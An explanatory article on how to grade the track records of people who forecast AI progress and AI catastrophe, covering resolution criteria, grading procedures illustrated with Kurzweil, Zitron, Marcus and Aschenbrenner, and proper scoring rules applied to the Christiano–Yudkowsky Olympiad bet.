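# Judging the track records of AI risk forecasters who revise, reframe or withhold their predictions

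## What a forecasting record is, and why AI risk makes one hard to read

A forecasting record, or track record, is the set of predictions a person has made, together with what happened afterwards. Since the 2000s, a growing number of researchers and company leaders have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly one as severe as human extinction. Others think these warnings are baseless. People who hear a confident claim from either side usually lack the time or training to test the argument, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker. A good track record is one of the better reasons to defer to someone, which means moving one's belief towards theirs because of who they are, apart from their arguments.

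People disagree about what counts as a record. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 requires forecasters to register predictions in advance, word them so that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The post contrasts this with a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble in the markets, never gives a date, and takes credit after every fall. By that standard, hardly anyone who writes about AI risk has a record. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel used the term more loosely in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), where he counted overconfident arguments as well as predictions that missed their dates. The looser usage covers far more people, but it leaves the grading to the critic, and Garfinkel acknowledges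 that he picked examples unfavourable to Yudkowsky.

That subject was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the fear of AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky now thinks it almost certain that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, will kill everyone. Public argument about AI forecasts keeps returning to him and a handful of others. Robin Hanson, an economist, debated him in 2008 over how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes dated forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November 2026 she judged Anthropic to have already crossed its own threshold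 for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns about a technology that his company sells. Among the sceptics, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* as fiction, according to *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) on the Romanian news site HotNews.ro. The technology writer Ed Zitron argues that the AI business is a financial bubble.

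### The basic terms

A forecast is a statement about a future event that someone can later compare with what happened. "AI will transform society" is too vague to count. "An AI system will reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" is specific enough to check once someone has decided which systems qualify and who marks the papers. These rules, fixed in advance, are called the forecast's resolution criteria.

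*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how much work it takes to write good criteria. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other that AI would bring explosive growth. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the earlier peak, MacAskill's side cannot win just because the economy rebounds from a recession. The parties also named the official data series, agreed to count only humans in the population, and chose which data release would decide a close call. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if its probability of winning is 60,000 ÷ 300,000, or 20%.

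A timeline is a forecaster's view of when a given level of AI will arrive, best given as a probability for each date. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. People often summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, or its mode, the single most likely date. If someone gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 40% across later years, the mode is 2027 but the median falls in 2029. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's mode for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, as 2027 and his median as 2028. Several co-authors had later medians.

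A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A single event is therefore very little evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated.

The term p(doom) means a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten recounts lowering his own probability of extinction from 33% to 20–25% after studying a forecasting tournament. The organisers defined catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. People who quote a p(doom) in an interview rarely define it as precisely. Softer phrases are even more ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes an OpenAI employee who complained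 that some people say "loss of control" when they mean extinction and others when they mean a gradual loss of human influence.

### Four kinds of claim

People who talk about AI risk tend to mix four kinds of claim, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

| Kind of claim | Example | When a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of arrival | A 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | Around the date, if the forecaster defined the milestone |
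| Capability by a date | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | On the date, often with little dispute |
| How AI will develop | One small project leaps ahead of everyone else | Bit by bit, and mostly by argument |
| Probability of catastrophe | A 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | Never directly |

Forecasts of when AI will arrive are hard to judge partly because forecasters mean different things by arrival. Mowshowitz lists several endpoints that "timelines" can refer to, among them a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, defines its endpoint more exactly. Its main milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which a company would rather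 dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI. All the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027. Even this definition depends on a choice that no company will actually face, so outsiders will have to infer whether the milestone has been reached. A missed median also doesn't refute a forecaster by itself, since someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening by a certain year expects that year to pass without it half the time.

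The best predictions for testing a forecaster are those that say when AI will have a particular capability. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* made several. Astral Codex Ten judged the essay strikingly accurate overall, but noted that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025 as he had expected, and that the wave of AI propaganda he predicted had not come. Company targets also attach dates to capabilities, but they should be treated separately. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI reports strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called that date an internal goal and added that the company might fail completely. A goal with that caveat gives no probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

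Claims about how AI will develop concern whether progress will be sudden or gradual, and whether it will happen in one project or many. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose few deep insights produce an AI that can rewrite itself and quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel thinks the following decade fitted Hanson's side better, because progress used enormous amounts of computing power and data, though he grants that Hanson did not foresee today's learning systems either. Yudkowsky's scenario had no deadline, so readers can only judge which man's view fits later events better, and they disagree.

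There is little evidence so far that forecasters' accuracy on other questions helps identify whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe to trust. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in particular risks, and some were superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, the first 38 to resolve, with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

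### Why forecasts of catastrophe resist scoring

Nobody could score forecasts of AI-caused extinction if it happened, and survival often gives little evidence about which forecasts were better. The tournament's experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Survival is therefore likely on both views, at 97% and 99.6%, and a reader who began undecided between them would reach 2100 only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Survival is stronger evidence against a confident forecast with a near date. If someone had given 95% to extinction by 2030, reaching 2031 would favour the superforecasters over that person by about twenty to one. A confident forecast with no date cannot be tested this way, because its holder can always say that extinction is still to come.

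Betting solves only part of the problem. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan describes the mechanism in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, which announces a second wager on the same terms: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." It is less clear what the bet shows about Yudkowsky's beliefs, because his break-even probability depends on what he could earn on the money. Ignoring interest, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation over the thirteen years, he would break even at about 35%, and at 5.5% he would profit even with no chance of doom. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Commenting under the announcement, Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect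 a strong view on his part.

The main questions also resolve late. When the institute reported, 134 of the tournament's 172 questions were still open, and the next batch resolves in 2030. One of those is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists; superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions get clear answers but may have little to do with extinction, while the questions that matter most may take decades to settle. As a stopgap, they propose asking teams of proven forecasters to predict each other's estimates, which gives feedback in days. They concede that two teams can agree because they share a mistake.

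People may also forecast differently when the outcome is further in the future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They read this as consistent with people making bolder forecasts when there is less risk of embarrassment. The same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely expected the danger to come later, so the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

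The early questions that do resolve tend to have correlated outcomes. In the tournament, AI beat expectations on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and then on the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. A single error, expecting slower progress in language models, could account for most of these four misses. Someone who simply expected fast progress would likewise get four successes from one good guess. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore recommend early indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, but AI benchmarks tend to correlate strongly with each other.

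Finally, a warning may prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues make their 2027 forecast conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they also call for such a slowdown. The Indian Express reported that Amodei has publicly urged a voluntary one, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the companies slow down substantially, the condition fails and the forecast goes ungraded. The condition is reasonable, but it would protect the forecasters less if they had said beforehand how large a slowdown counts as substantial.

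### How a record becomes hard to read

Forecasting records are hard to read partly because forecasters may change their dates. Kokotajlo moved his dates later around the start of 2026. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for AI that can take over a company's software engineering had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. To judge such changes, a reader needs to know whether evidence drove each one or the deadline was just getting close.

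When a forecast fails, the forecaster may offer an excuse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock mention a common one, that the prediction would have come true if others had not bungled some policy. Such an excuse can be correct, so the reader needs to know whether anything besides the forecaster's word supports it.

Sometimes forecasters reframe a claim, giving it a new meaning. Yudkowsky has said that he did better than Hanson in their debate, judging by what has happened since. Jotto999 objected that a judgment made after the fact, about claims without numbers, is not a forecasting record. Settling that dispute requires going back to what each man said in 2008 and how listeners could fairly have understood it.

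Forecasters also leave some claims in place without revising or retracting them. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and in 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. He later disavowed his work from before 2003 as a whole. Garfinkel, who had not read all of Yudkowsky's writing, knew of no place where he had publicly addressed these specific errors. In a full retraction, the forecaster names the claim and says it was wrong. How much does the lack of a full retraction matter after twenty-five years?

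Some forecasts also stay private, at least for a time. Yudkowsky has called naming particular years "cognitively harmful", but has conceded that his behaviour points to a median well before 2050. Kokotajlo promised a sequel to his 2021 essay that would cover 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him and limited what he could say in public. The sequel came out only after he left.

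## Turning public statements into claims that can be graded

Few of the people who argue about AI risk registered their predictions in advance. Anyone who wants to judge their records has to go back through books, blog posts and talks and turn what they said into claims that events could confirm or contradict. This takes many small decisions, which can greatly change the result. For example, published accuracy figures for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has made dated predictions about technology since the 1980s, range from 7% to 86%.

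### The procedure

Graders should make as many decisions as possible about how to grade before they start, because most of these decisions are easy to bias once graders can see partial results.

1. Choose the corpus, the body of statements to search. It might be one book, or every post on a blog between two dates. People often speak more loosely on podcasts than in print, so this choice can make the same person look careful or reckless. The choice of people matters too. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions* (2022), started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that his own opinions would not pick the targets. None of them did well, so he added some better forecasters from memory, and conceded that this could introduce bias.

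2. Sample the claims by a rule fixed in advance, either by taking all of them or by drawing at random. Critics tend to pick the embarrassing ones, as Garfinkel did for Yudkowsky. Forecasters tend to remember their successes. Luu points out that someone who gets 20 predictions right out of 500 can advertise twenty hits with an accuracy of 4%.

3. Copy the original wording, with its date and the sentences around it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting mass famine in the 1970s. According to Luu, he later changed this to the "1970s and 1980s", so anyone who grades the revised text gives him ten extra years.

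4. Fix the deadline and the threshold. If the speaker gave neither, the grader has to supply them or set the claim aside. Supplying them is risky, because a grader who knows what happened can pick a threshold that events just met or just missed.

5. Record the stated confidence. Percentages can go in as they stand. A grader who turns "no chance" into 99.9% has added something to the record, and should keep the original phrase next to the number.

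6. Drop tautologies, claims that could hardly turn out false. Dropping a forecaster's easy successes lowers the hit rate and keeping them raises it, so the grader needs to write this rule down before marking anything.

7. Have several judges grade each claim separately, ideally without knowing who made it, and report how often they disagree. Judges from a single community may share its mistakes. Luu raises this objection to the volunteers who graded Kurzweil, many of whom came from LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

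8. Publish the share of claims that nobody could grade. Suppose a commentator makes 100 statements about the future, 20 are specific enough to check, and 15 of those come true. The commentator was right on 75% of the checkable claims, but only 15% of the statements were both checkable and true. If the grader prints only the 75%, vagueness costs the commentator nothing.

### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

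Kurzweil calculated the 86% figure himself. He graded 147 of his predictions, counting 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two, for a total of 127. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, repeated the figure in an article, and it spread from there.

Luu followed a link in that article to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, retrieved the version that was online at the time, and graded it. He found 4 correct out of 59, just under 7%. Including three borderline items would have made the score 7 out of 62, or 11%. Luu has since written that the 7% and the 86% describe exactly the same predictions, but this can't be right, because the Wikipedia list included predictions for 2019 and Kurzweil's 86% (127 out of 147) was already circulating in 2013.

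*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports a third attempt. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI predictions, split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle, though most rated only some of the statements. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave much harsher ratings.

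| Judge | Material | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own predictions | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Statements about 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | 59 predictions from Wikipedia | True as written | 7% |

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap. Without the 12 near misses, he would still score 115 out of 147, or 78%. How each judge read the words matters much more. One commenter under Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to count a multicore processor as several computers and to call a product common once it was on sale. Luu required real use by the stated date. Kurzweil had predicted that in the early 2000s telephones would translate between callers and robotic leg braces would let paraplegic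 people walk. Luu marked both predictions wrong because phone translation was hopeless in 2010 and the leg braces may have existed only as prototypes. A judge who accepted prototypes could have marked the leg brace prediction correct.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong listed this as two statements, and one of the volunteers reported marking the first false and the second true. That gives Kurzweil 50% on the sentence, while a grader who treated it as a single prediction would have given him zero.

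People disagreed about how to combine the ratings. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong had volunteers rate another 105 statements from the same book. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the results on his blog Cold Takes. He took 12% of the predictions to be true and called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that the 12% was a share of all the ratings pooled together, which gave some statements more weight than others because volunteers had skipped statements as they pleased. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true".

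Luu was right about the pooling, but averaging can be harsh when a few judges disagree strongly with the rest. If eight judges out of ten rate a statement true (1 on the scale) and two rate it false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu counts that as a miss, but the median rating of 1 would have made it a hit.

No outside grading supports a figure near 86%. The volunteers' figures are probably the best guide to how closely Kurzweil's picture of 2009 resembled the real one, since several people judged a large set of claims from one book. Luu's figure is a better measure of how often Kurzweil's exact words came true on time. Luu's grading also weakens the common defence that a low score is respectable for someone who makes bold predictions, because the few hits Luu found were mostly safe predictions, such as cochlear implants being widely used in 2019.

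### The audit of Ed Zitron

In 2026, Luu graded predictions again, this time those of a sceptic, Ed Zitron. He had seen a Reddit post mocking Zitron's failed predictions and could not tell whether its author had chosen them fairly. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He excluded cases where he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron, as well as predictions that were unfalsifiable, nearly tautological or not yet due.

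Using ChatGPT to choose which of Zitron's claims to grade is better than grading from memory, but not as good as a fixed sampling rule. Zitron publishes a lot, and nobody knows how ChatGPT chose among his claims. It may well have favoured those people had already argued about online.

Zitron's clearest miss was about Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google had forecast 500 million users by the end of the year, which Zitron called "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million. His claim is easy to grade because the forecast he rejected had a specific number and deadline. He also wrote that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no realistic buyer, but it later sold for $60 billion. In 2024 he argued that language models had little room left to improve, partly because they would keep making things up as often as before, but they have improved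 a great deal since.

Other claims are harder to grade. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Those figures contradict the claim about growth, but they don't quite refute the claim that Meta is dying, because Zitron gave no date and Luu grants that someone could say it just hasn't died yet. Luu therefore spends more time on Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside firm's estimate that fewer people were using Facebook. Most other estimates suggested the opposite.

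One of Zitron's predictions shows why the original wording matters. The Reddit critic had listed as a failure his prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu checked the post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction was correct as written. Luu still didn't score it, because OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, and a company in that position nearly always has to find money or fail. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removed a success from the record of someone Luu was criticising, and another grader could have kept the claim because OpenAI might have cut its spending instead.

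Luu is hostile to Zitron. He calls much of Zitron's work nonsense, compares his supporters to fans of demagogues, and suspects that Zitron's anger is an act. He also reads some of Zitron's insults as claims of at least 99.9999% confidence, a number Zitron never gave. Luu's hostility hardly matters for a claim like the one about Gemini, because anyone can compare 500 million with 750 million, but it matters more for vaguer claims, since he did the grading alone. He says the post almost certainly contains errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about the earlier GPT-4.5. He thinks a team of independent raters would grade the predictions better, but doubts that anyone would want to do it.

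### Gary Marcus and the 2,218 claims

Language models can extract and score claims from a much larger body of writing. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt (2026), covers all 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 claims and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Of the claims that could be checked, more were right than wrong.

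Using every post avoids cherry-picking, but the grading is weak. No human verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion preserved on frontpage, the dataset's creator agreed that the main set of scores rested on Claude's judgment and came without reasons or sources for each claim. Readers therefore can't tell why Claude marked particular claims as supported, such as the claim that Tesla's product names could be causing deaths. The creator thought the broad patterns were still informative. For example, 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, were graded as supported, while 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble were graded as contradicted.

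Even these patterns depend on how reliable the models are as judges. Lenz, a company with a commercial interest in fact-checking, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims on a four-point scale from true to false. All five agreed on only 33%. Some of the disagreements may be as small as "true" against "mostly true", but choosing a different model would change many verdicts. An inexpensive check would be to have people grade a random sample of 100 of Marcus's claims using sources. That would show how often the models err, to within about ten percentage points.

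A bigger problem is that many of the 2,218 claims are not forecasts. One is that the driver-assistance systems of early 2023 could not handle real-world complexity, which described the technology at the time. Critics in the discussion found others that nobody would dispute, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", a complaint about an AI-generated image or video. Easy claims like these can dominate a hit rate. A commentator might say nine times that chatbots make mistakes and once that the AI industry will collapse this year. If the industry thrives, the commentator still scores 90%, despite being wrong about the claim people would remember and act on.

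Claims without dates can inflate a forecaster's hit rate if a grader counts them when they come true and otherwise leaves them out. In 2023 Marcus suggested that OpenAI might someday be seen as the WeWork of AI, a reference to the office-rental company whose value collapsed. That claim will count as a success if OpenAI fails, but it has no deadline after which it would count as a miss.

The score for a claim about what AI can't do depends on when it is graded. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on LessWrong, describes several such claims that later models overturned. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple problems that the language model GPT-2 couldn't solve. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them, so he wrote a new list of 15, and a year after that GPT-4 could solve most of those. His lists accurately described the models he tested but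 were poor evidence for his larger conclusion that researchers needed a different approach. A grader has to decide whether to score the lists or the conclusion.

Marcus has also graded himself, at least using a list he had published in advance. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) sorted his predictions by confidence, with 17 in the top group. At the end of the year he counted 16 of those 17 as correct. But in nine of the 17, he predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or limited regulation. In three of those nine, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue to "haunt" generative AI. These three would almost certainly have come true or failed together, so they are closer to one success than to three.

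Marcus ran into the same problem with self-grading as Kurzweil. He judged his seven core predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", but a critic who graded the same seven at his request gave him 3.25 out of 7. They disagreed, for instance, about his prediction of no massive advance, which he had explained as "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". Marcus counted it as correct because OpenAI released nothing under that name in 2024. The critic counted it as wrong because that year brought the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus called the critique uncharitable. He could have prevented much of the argument by specifying in the original prediction which advances would count.

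### Grading a story

A scenario is harder to grade than a list of predictions, because its author tells a connected story and rarely says which details are meant as forecasts. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, for example, goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. Asking whether the whole story came true would be pointless, because if a scenario has 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1%. The grader has to break the story into separate claims and mark each one, while remembering that later events often depend on earlier ones.

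Astral Codex Ten found two errors in the essay, one about Diplomacy and one about AI propaganda, and a simple count of them would lose information. AI succeeded at Diplomacy three years before Kokotajlo's date, so his prediction is a miss if graded as "in 2025" but a hit if graded as "by 2025". If both errors are counted as misses, readers can't see that they point in opposite directions, because he expected success at Diplomacy too late and the social effect of AI propaganda too early or too strongly. The direction of the errors is more useful than their number to a reader deciding how to adjust Kokotajlo's next forecast.

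The favourable verdict on the essay as a whole is also partly an impression. Impressions of scenarios tend to be too favourable, because readers notice details that match the news and easily forget those that never happened. A grader could guard against this by listing every checkable claim in the essay before looking any of them up.

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard published two years later reduced the essay to eight main predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and did not grade the two about the more distant future.

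| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025/26 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Spending accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027/28 | Open |
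| Intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

These grades could be reported as three out of four or three out of eight, but neither score would mean much, because "on track" describes a trend that could still change. The first prediction was nearly due, so the grader could have tried to settle it. The evidence was a score of about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks, and whether that counts as outpacing graduates depends on a threshold Aschenbrenner did not set.

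The grader is more careful about the prediction that the scorecard marks as wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected leading companies to guard their algorithms and leave open-source models behind. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. On a narrower reading, which the grader acknowledged, Aschenbrenner was right because the best models were still proprietary. But the grader chose the reading that a careful reader would have taken away in 2024, partly because much of Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on it. The grader also committed to reopening the verdict if the gap grew to more than about 18 months and stayed there for two generations of models. Few graders state such a condition in advance, though doing so makes a verdict much easier to challenge.

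### Why a hit rate needs a measure of difficulty

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, avoids many of these problems. Each edition publishes a short, fixed list of predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them in public, including the failures. But the yearly hit rate combines predictions that things will stay much the same with predictions that something new will happen. The 2023 edition, for example, predicted that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, and also that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the American singles chart or Spotify's list of the year's hits. Benaich and his colleagues could raise their hit rate by making more predictions of the first kind, without getting any better at forecasting.

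By 2022, Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his resolved bets. Luu, who admires the record, notes that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. This is a good way to win bets, and his willingness to take one is informative. But a forecaster who works this way will not predict a major change until it is already very likely, so a perfect record is little evidence that he would see one coming.

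The best measure of a prediction's difficulty is what informed people expected at the time. *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, turned some of Marcus's predictions for 2025 into questions for users to forecast. Users gave AGI only a 4% chance of arriving that year. Marcus was right that it would not, and Elon Musk had publicly guessed that it might, but nearly everyone on the site would have been right too. Users gave a 75% chance to a "GPT-5 level" model by the end of the year. Marcus had suggested, with low confidence, that there might be none, so a clear success on that question would have been much stronger evidence of his forecasting skill.

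With such probabilities for every item, a grader can estimate how many hits someone would get by adopting the crowd's forecasts. If Metaculus users had given each of Marcus's 17 confident predictions a 94% chance, a reader who agreed with them would expect about 16 hits, the number Marcus claimed.

Older predictions usually have no crowd forecasts to compare them with, and people who already know the outcome are poor judges of what once seemed obvious. The best substitute is evidence from the time. One commenter on Armstrong's results recalled reading Kurzweil's book in high school, when it first came out, and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen such annotated copies would show which of Kurzweil's correct predictions ordinary readers in 1999 already expected.

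## Scoring forecasts that carry numbers

A hit rate treats a prediction made with 55% confidence the same as one made with 99%. If forecasters attach probabilities to their claims, a grader can instead use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

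### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so scores from two publications are directly comparable only if both use the same version.

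To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p. The first is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Some reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. Scoring forecasts by their plain distance from the outcome, without squaring it, would reward people for exaggerating. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 by reporting 70%, but a better score of 0.30 by reporting 100%.

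The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so scores closer to zero are better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the best report is again p = q.

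The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% has a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.980 of someone who gave it 1%. Their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −4.6, and a forecaster who gave it 0% would score minus infinity. People who argue about AI catastrophe often disagree about whether a probability is 3% or 0.3%, a difference that barely changes the Brier score.

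A reader can also use the logarithmic score to work out how much an outcome should change their relative confidence in two forecasters. The first forecaster's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first gave to the outcome divided by the probability the second gave. The reader can multiply their earlier odds favoring the first forecaster over the second by this ratio to get their updated odds.

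Neither rule adjusts for how hard the questions are. If 10% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets an excellent Brier score of 0.09 without knowing which events are more likely. Forecasters can also improve their average by skipping hard questions, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same ones.

### What the Olympiad bet settled

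Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. The two looked for questions on which their forecasts differed, and after a lot of effort they settled on one. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%.

The event happened in July 2025. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems under contest time limits and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI had former medallists grade the proofs, so its score might have been disputed, but the Olympiad certified the same score for a Google DeepMind system.

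| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% |
| Brier score, since it happened | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Logarithmic score, since it happened | −2.53 | −1.83 |
| Brier score if it had not happened | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano, though both scored far worse than someone who had given a 50% forecast. The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky being the better guide to questions like this one, and a reader who had favoured Christiano by four to one should still favour him by two to one. If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and hardly anyone would have had reason to change their mind. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise.

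It would take many such questions to show who is better. Suppose Christiano kept giving 8% and Yudkowsky 16% to a long series of independent events, and 16% was right. Each question would add, on average, 0.16 × ln 2 + 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.92), or about 0.034, to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To reach 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, the logarithm would have to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which would take around 87 questions. If 8% was right, it would take about 106 questions to reach 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Far fewer questions are needed when the forecasters disagree more. If one person says 30% and the other 70%, and one of them is right, about nine questions are enough.

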